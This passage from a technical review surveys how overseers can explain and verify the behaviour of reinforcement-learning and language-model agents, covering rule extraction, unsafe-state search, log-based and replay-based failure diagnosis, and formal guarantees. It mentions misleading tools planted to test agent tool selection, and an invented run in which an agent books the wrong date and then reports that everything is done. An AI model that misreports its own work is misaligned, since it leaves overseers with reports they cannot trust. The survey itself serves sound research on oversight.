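In six Pac-Man levels, LEGIBLE's rules revealed a weakness in 8% to 16% of tests, compared with at most 4% for randomly generated rules. In five driving environments, LEGIBLE's rules revealed weaknesses in 5% to 16% of tests, but random rules did better in three of the environments, with rates of up to 24%. The significance threshold was 0.05, so a few per cent of useless rules could pass by chance. That makes the lowest figure, 5% on an ordinary motorway, weak evidence.

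The rules also improved the policies. In one motorway environment, enforcing some of them raised the average reward from 48 to 194, while training the original policy for twice as long raised it only to 74. The explanations therefore led to useful rules, although the experiments don't separate LIME's contribution from that of the other steps.

The method uses no human participants and no proof. Each rule needs to match only 90% of the policy's recorded decisions, so it is not a sufficient explanation. The method also detects lost reward, which isn't always a danger. For example, the Pac-Man policies sometimes walked into walls, which lost them one point per step. But a rare, catastrophic decision might hardly change the average reward over a few hundred episodes.

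### Searching for an unsafe state directly

When an overseer can state exactly what the policy must never do, a verifier can search for a violation without explaining anything. For the braking vehicle, it would look for a state in which an obstacle is near, the speed is high and the vehicle does not brake:

$$\exists x \in \mathbb{F}:\quad x_{\text{obstacle}} = 1 \;\wedge\; x_{\text{speed}} = 1 \;\wedge\; \pi(x) \neq \text{brake}$$

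One query answers the question for every state in the domain, while explaining a single state takes one query per feature. With the search, nobody has to choose the right state in advance or recognise a suspicious explanation.

A sufficient explanation can sometimes prove a violation too. For example, an explanation that leaves out the GridWorld agent's obstacle sensors may do so. But an explanation that includes those sensors proves nothing about whether the agent is safe in other states.

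Some dangers only appear after several steps, so a property of a single action is not enough. Combining a world model like the one used for shields with a fixed policy gives a process with known transition probabilities. A model checker can then compute, from any state, the probability that the policy will violate the safety property. An overseer could compare that figure with the lowest risk any policy could achieve. If the policy's risk is 30% and the lowest possible risk is 1%, the policy is at fault. If both are 30%, no policy could have done better from that state. The sets of obstacles behind a simulated crash don't distinguish between these two cases. However, this comparison requires an accurate model that is small enough to analyse.

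Direct verification also can't find a fault that nobody has thought to describe. Before Delfosse and colleagues looked at the decision tree, few people would have thought to check whether a Pong agent ignores the ball. Explanations are most valuable for faults of this kind, and the evidence about them is thin:

| Study | How the tested states were chosen | Comparison with a sound policy or model | Human participants | Proof |
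|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrey and colleagues | by the researchers | no | none | no |
| Delfosse and colleagues | by the researchers | yes, after removing the shortcut | none | path forces the tree's action |
| Adebayo and colleagues | with and without the planted cue | yes | 200 | no |
| Engelhardt and colleagues | at random from normal runs | no | none | no |
| Goel and colleagues | at two points in training | no | none | no |
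| Shefin and colleagues | by estimated risk | yes, with a safety patch | 270 | no |
| Rieder and colleagues | all states in the world model | no | none | risk in the model and the shield's decisions |
| Tappler and colleagues | wherever a rule applied | policy with and without the rule | none | no |

None of these studies gave participants sufficient explanations of an agent's policy and asked them to find unsafe behaviour. Bassan and colleagues, Selvey and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues measured how large such explanations are and how long they take to compute, but not whether they help an overseer.

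The design used by Adebayo and colleagues would suit such a test. Researchers could train pairs of policies, one sound and one with a planted shortcut, and not tell participants what to look for. Some participants would see sufficient explanations, some would see SHAP scores, and others only the agent's behaviour. A fourth group could change the features and rerun the policy. That group matters because simple experiments of this kind confirmed the faults in both Amidar and Pong.

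## Language-model agents that act through tools

The agents in the earlier cases read a fixed set of numbers, facts or pixels and picked from a short list of actions. A language-model agent reads text, such as a customer's request and the results of a database search, and writes text in reply. Some of this text calls tools, which are programs that search, book, pay or delete. A task can take dozens of steps, and the run succeeds or fails as a whole.

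Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, compare feature attribution with explanations drawn from the log of a run. They began with a fixed task, classifying job advertisements as IT or non-IT, and measured how stable the ranking of words was when they perturbed the text. The rank correlation was 0.86 for a logistic regression and 0.61 for a small neural network. The higher figure is unsurprising because a linear model's SHAP scores follow directly from its weights. Rankings can be much less stable for a neural network, even on a task that suits feature attribution.

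### What the features of a run are

Applying feature attribution to an agent first requires choosing which output to explain and which features to score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the output could be one token (a word or part of a word), a whole reply or the correctness of the answer, and the features could be tokens, sentences or documents. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) treats each observation and action in the history as a feature. *AgentSHAP* (2025) treats the tools the agent may call as features and estimates their Shapley values by sampling. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) argues against any single ranking of features, because one action can contain several decisions. For example, an agent that issues a refund decides both whether to pay and how much, and the two decisions may depend on different messages.

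Chaduvula and colleagues used much coarser features. They gave the log of each run to a second language model, GPT-5, through a log-analysis tool called Docent. GPT-5 judged whether the agent had violated each of six requirements, without being told whether the run had succeeded. These yes-or-no verdicts are the log-based diagnosis. The researchers then trained a logistic regression to predict success from the six verdicts and applied SHAP to it. The SHAP scores therefore explain the regression rather than the agent itself, and the regression receives none of the agent's text. The study used LIME only on the job advertisements.

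The runs came from two benchmarks. TAU-bench Airline has 50 customer-service tasks, such as changing a booking, and AssistantBench has 33 tasks that require searching the web. The published percentages imply these numbers of runs with each violation:

| Requirement violated | Airline: 19 failed runs | Airline: 31 successful runs | Mean absolute SHAP score (airline) | AssistantBench: 31 failed runs | AssistantBench: 2 successful runs |
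|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| actions fit the user's intent | 12 | 13 | 0.473 | 24 | 2 |
| consistent tracking of the state | 10 | 6 | 0.422 | 14 | 1 |
| valid tool calls | 6 | 14 | 0.415 | 17 | 1 |
| right choice of tool | 5 | 9 | 0.122 | 15 | 0 |
| noticing and repairing errors | 13 | 21 | 0.115 | 16 | 1 |
| keeping to a plan | 4 | 4 | 0.090 | 1 | 0 |

The main finding concerns state tracking, or whether the agent keeps an accurate picture of the situation. In the airline runs, state-tracking violations were 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Runs with a violation succeeded 37.5% of the time, while those without one succeeded 73.5% of the time, which Chaduvula and colleagues describe as a 49% reduction in the probability of success. They acknowledge that their method mainly supports conclusions about correlation.

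Even the correlation is uncertain with so few runs. A gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. With six requirements, the probability that at least one would have such a gap by chance could be as high as 16%. The study's table also lists 28 successes and 22 failures for the airline tasks, but the percentages match only 31 successes and 19 failures.

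The AssistantBench result is weaker still. Chaduvula and colleagues call a wrong choice of tool "decisive" because it appears only in failed runs, but only two of the 33 runs succeeded. If the 15 violations had been distributed at random among the runs, there would have been a 29% chance that neither successful run had one. They also call departing from a plan a hard blocker, based on one run.

### A wrong booking date, explained both ways

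In an invented airline run, a customer asks to move a flight to 13 May, looks at the options, and changes the request to 14 May. The agent confirms 14 May. Several steps later, it calls the rebooking tool with 13 May, reports that everything is done, and fails the benchmark's check.

If the judge finds only violations of state tracking and of the user's intent, it can cite the message with the new date and the call with the old one, so a developer knows where to look.

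The SHAP scores can be roughly reconstructed from the published averages. If a violation occurs in a share $p$ of the runs and has weight $w$ in the regression, its score is $w(1-p)$ in runs where it occurs and $-wp$ in the others, so the mean absolute score is $2p(1-p)|w|$. State-tracking violations occur in 16 of the 50 runs, which gives a weight of about −0.97 and a score of −0.66 in this run, roughly halving the predicted odds of success. The violated intent has a score of −0.47. The tool calls were all valid, which has a score of −0.35 because invalid calls were more common in successful runs. The other three scores are below 0.2 in absolute value.

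SHAP could not have located the error here because the six verdicts don't record the step or the date involved. Any run with the same verdicts gets the same SHAP scores, whether the agent confused a date or a passenger. Scoring each message in the history would have been a fairer test of Chaduvula and colleagues' conclusion that attribution cannot reliably diagnose a failed run.

The log shows that the customer asked for one date and the agent booked another, but not why. The agent may have lost track of the conversation, or an earlier list of flights on 13 May may have misled it. A log-based account is neither a feature attribution nor a sufficient explanation, because it records what happened without proving what would have happened under other conditions.

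### Rerunning the agent with one action changed

Rerunning the agent can provide some of the information missing from the log. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) changes one step, lets the agent continue from there, and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. When steps interact, the method uses Shapley values to divide the effect among them. In a synthetic test where two steps jointly caused the outcome, the two steps scored 0.44 and 0.45, and a third scored about 0. Shah also reports that the best language-model judges correctly identify the decisive step only about 14% of the time on the Who&When benchmark.

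Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use reruns to grade diagnoses. Their agents do back-office work for a simulated online shop, where an outdated refund policy or a memo with an innocuous title can lead them astray. A second model reads the log of a failed run and proposes one replacement action $a'$ at one step $t$. The program restores the exact state before that step, carries out $a'$, and lets the original agent finish the task five times. It does the same with the agent's own action $a_t$ as a placebo, since the agent might succeed on a second try anyway. With $Y_j = 1$ for a success and 0 for a failure, the score is

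$$\hat{\rho}(t,a') = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t,a') \;-\; \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t,a_t)$$

For the booking, the replacement could be the same call with 14 May as the date. If four of the five reruns then succeed and none of the placebo runs do, the score is 80 percentage points.

The best of 13 models averaged 51.3 points on 62 failed runs, and 5 of those runs were not repaired by any model. A successful repair resembles a contrastive explanation because it shows that changing an action changes the outcome, but it need not identify the original cause. For example, correcting the date in a tool call repairs the booking without revealing why the agent wrote the wrong date.

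Explaining a failure afterwards is also a different skill from preventing it. Canale and Soulis had five models watch runs in progress and let them replace one action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing finished runs but the worst at live supervision, and it scored 14.5 points lower live on the same runs.

### Why sufficient explanations do not carry over directly

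A sufficient explanation of the booking call would be a set of messages that guarantees the agent makes the call, whatever the other messages contain. Taken literally, this means any message outside the set could be replaced with "cancel everything". A good agent would then do something else, so the set would have to include nearly every message.

A narrower domain might include only messages with the same meaning, but a proof would need a precise definition of sameness of meaning. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026), no adequate mathematical model of tokens and changes of meaning exists yet. For images, researchers could use small changes in brightness instead, but Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) note in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* that the text describing a tool has "no natural perturbation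 radius". Even a finite list of alternatives soon becomes unmanageable, since varying ten words with 10,000 choices each gives $10^{40}$ texts.

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token and usually samples from these probabilities, so the same history can lead to different actions. Even the complete history may therefore not guarantee a particular tool call, in which case no sufficient explanation exists. Fixing the random seed restores a single action, but we then learn little about an agent that samples afresh each time. Alternatively, the definition can require only that the action keep a high enough probability.

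Size is also an obstacle. The largest network in the studies of sufficient explanations was a traffic-sign classifier with about 106,000 neurons, while language models have billions of parameters. Their attention layers, which combine information from different places in the text, are also harder to encode for a solver. These layers multiply computed quantities together, so fixing neurons as on or off doesn't make them linear.

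### Guarantees for language models so far

Researchers have obtained guarantees by asking narrower questions. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that the reply to one fixed prompt has a given property. Its program builds a tree of possible replies, always extending the most probable unfinished one. Suppose it has found complete replies with the right date that total 60% probability and complete replies with the wrong date that total 30%. The probability of the right date must then lie between 60% and 70%, and further search can only narrow the range. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) proves lower bounds on the probability of a harmful reply. Wadhwa and colleagues observe that such a bound can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe.

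A sufficiency proof has to vary the prompt, but both methods hold it fixed and vary the reply. Yeon and colleagues vary part of the input by adding misleading tools, some with labels such as "[official]", to the list from which an agent chooses. They run 1,000 trials of ten rounds each. For two kinds of misleading tool, they conclude with 95% confidence that the agent chooses acceptably in all ten rounds at most about 20% of the time. If the rounds were independent, an agent that chose acceptably in 85% of them would also do so in all ten only about 20% of the time, so the low bound doesn't imply that the agent usually chooses badly. The bound also applies only to their chosen distribution of tools.

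Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, get exact results by using small environments. They insert the state into a fixed prompt, fix the seed, and query the model in every state it can reach. In a taxi environment with limited fuel, three of five models were certain to run out. On a slippery frozen lake, four models had a 96% to 98% probability of falling into the water, compared with 18% for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth never fell in, but it could reach only four states, which did not include the goal.

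*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) comes closest to a sufficiency proof. It studies a small circuit that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. A solver proved that the circuit makes the same choice as a simple matching rule on 1,280 prompts, so within that set the opening mark determines the circuit's choice. But Somani had replaced attention heads with short programs and removed the normalisation layers, so the proof doesn't cover the original model. The solver also found a counterexample outside the set. The formal guarantees in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) are likewise limited to a restricted architecture.

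A statistical version of sufficiency works at any size. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, keep the features in an explanation, mask the rest, and test how often the prediction survives when they restore up to $r$ masked features at random. If it survives in all of $N$ samples, then with confidence $1-\delta$ at most a share $\varepsilon$ of such additions change it, provided that

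$$N \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\varepsilon)}$$

For 99% confidence and a share of 1%, 459 samples are enough. The remaining 1% could still include the one message that matters.

| Method | Held fixed | Varied | Guarantee | Model size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wadhwa and colleagues | one prompt | the reply | proved bounds on a probability | 4–70 billion |
| Yeon and colleagues | the agent and its original tools | requests and added tools | upper bound with 95% confidence | 4–14 billion |
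| Gross and colleagues | prompt template and seed | the state | exact probability of a bad event | 1.5–7 billion |
| Somani | a modified circuit | 1,280 prompts | proof of a two-way choice | 8,000, and a circuit in a model the size of GPT-2 |
| Jin and colleagues | features in the explanation | up to $r$ restored features | share of changed predictions, at a chosen confidence | any |

Fixed templates could also yield true sufficient explanations of tool calls, though Gross and colleagues don't compute any. For the booking, a developer could keep the wording and the seed fixed and vary only the requested date, the fare class and the number of passengers. With 30 dates, 3 classes and 4 group sizes, the developer could run all 360 histories. If a sufficient explanation of the call left out the requested date, it would prove that the agent books 13 May whichever of the 30 dates the customer requests,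 as long as the features in the explanation stay the same. The proof would not cover a customer who phrased the request differently.
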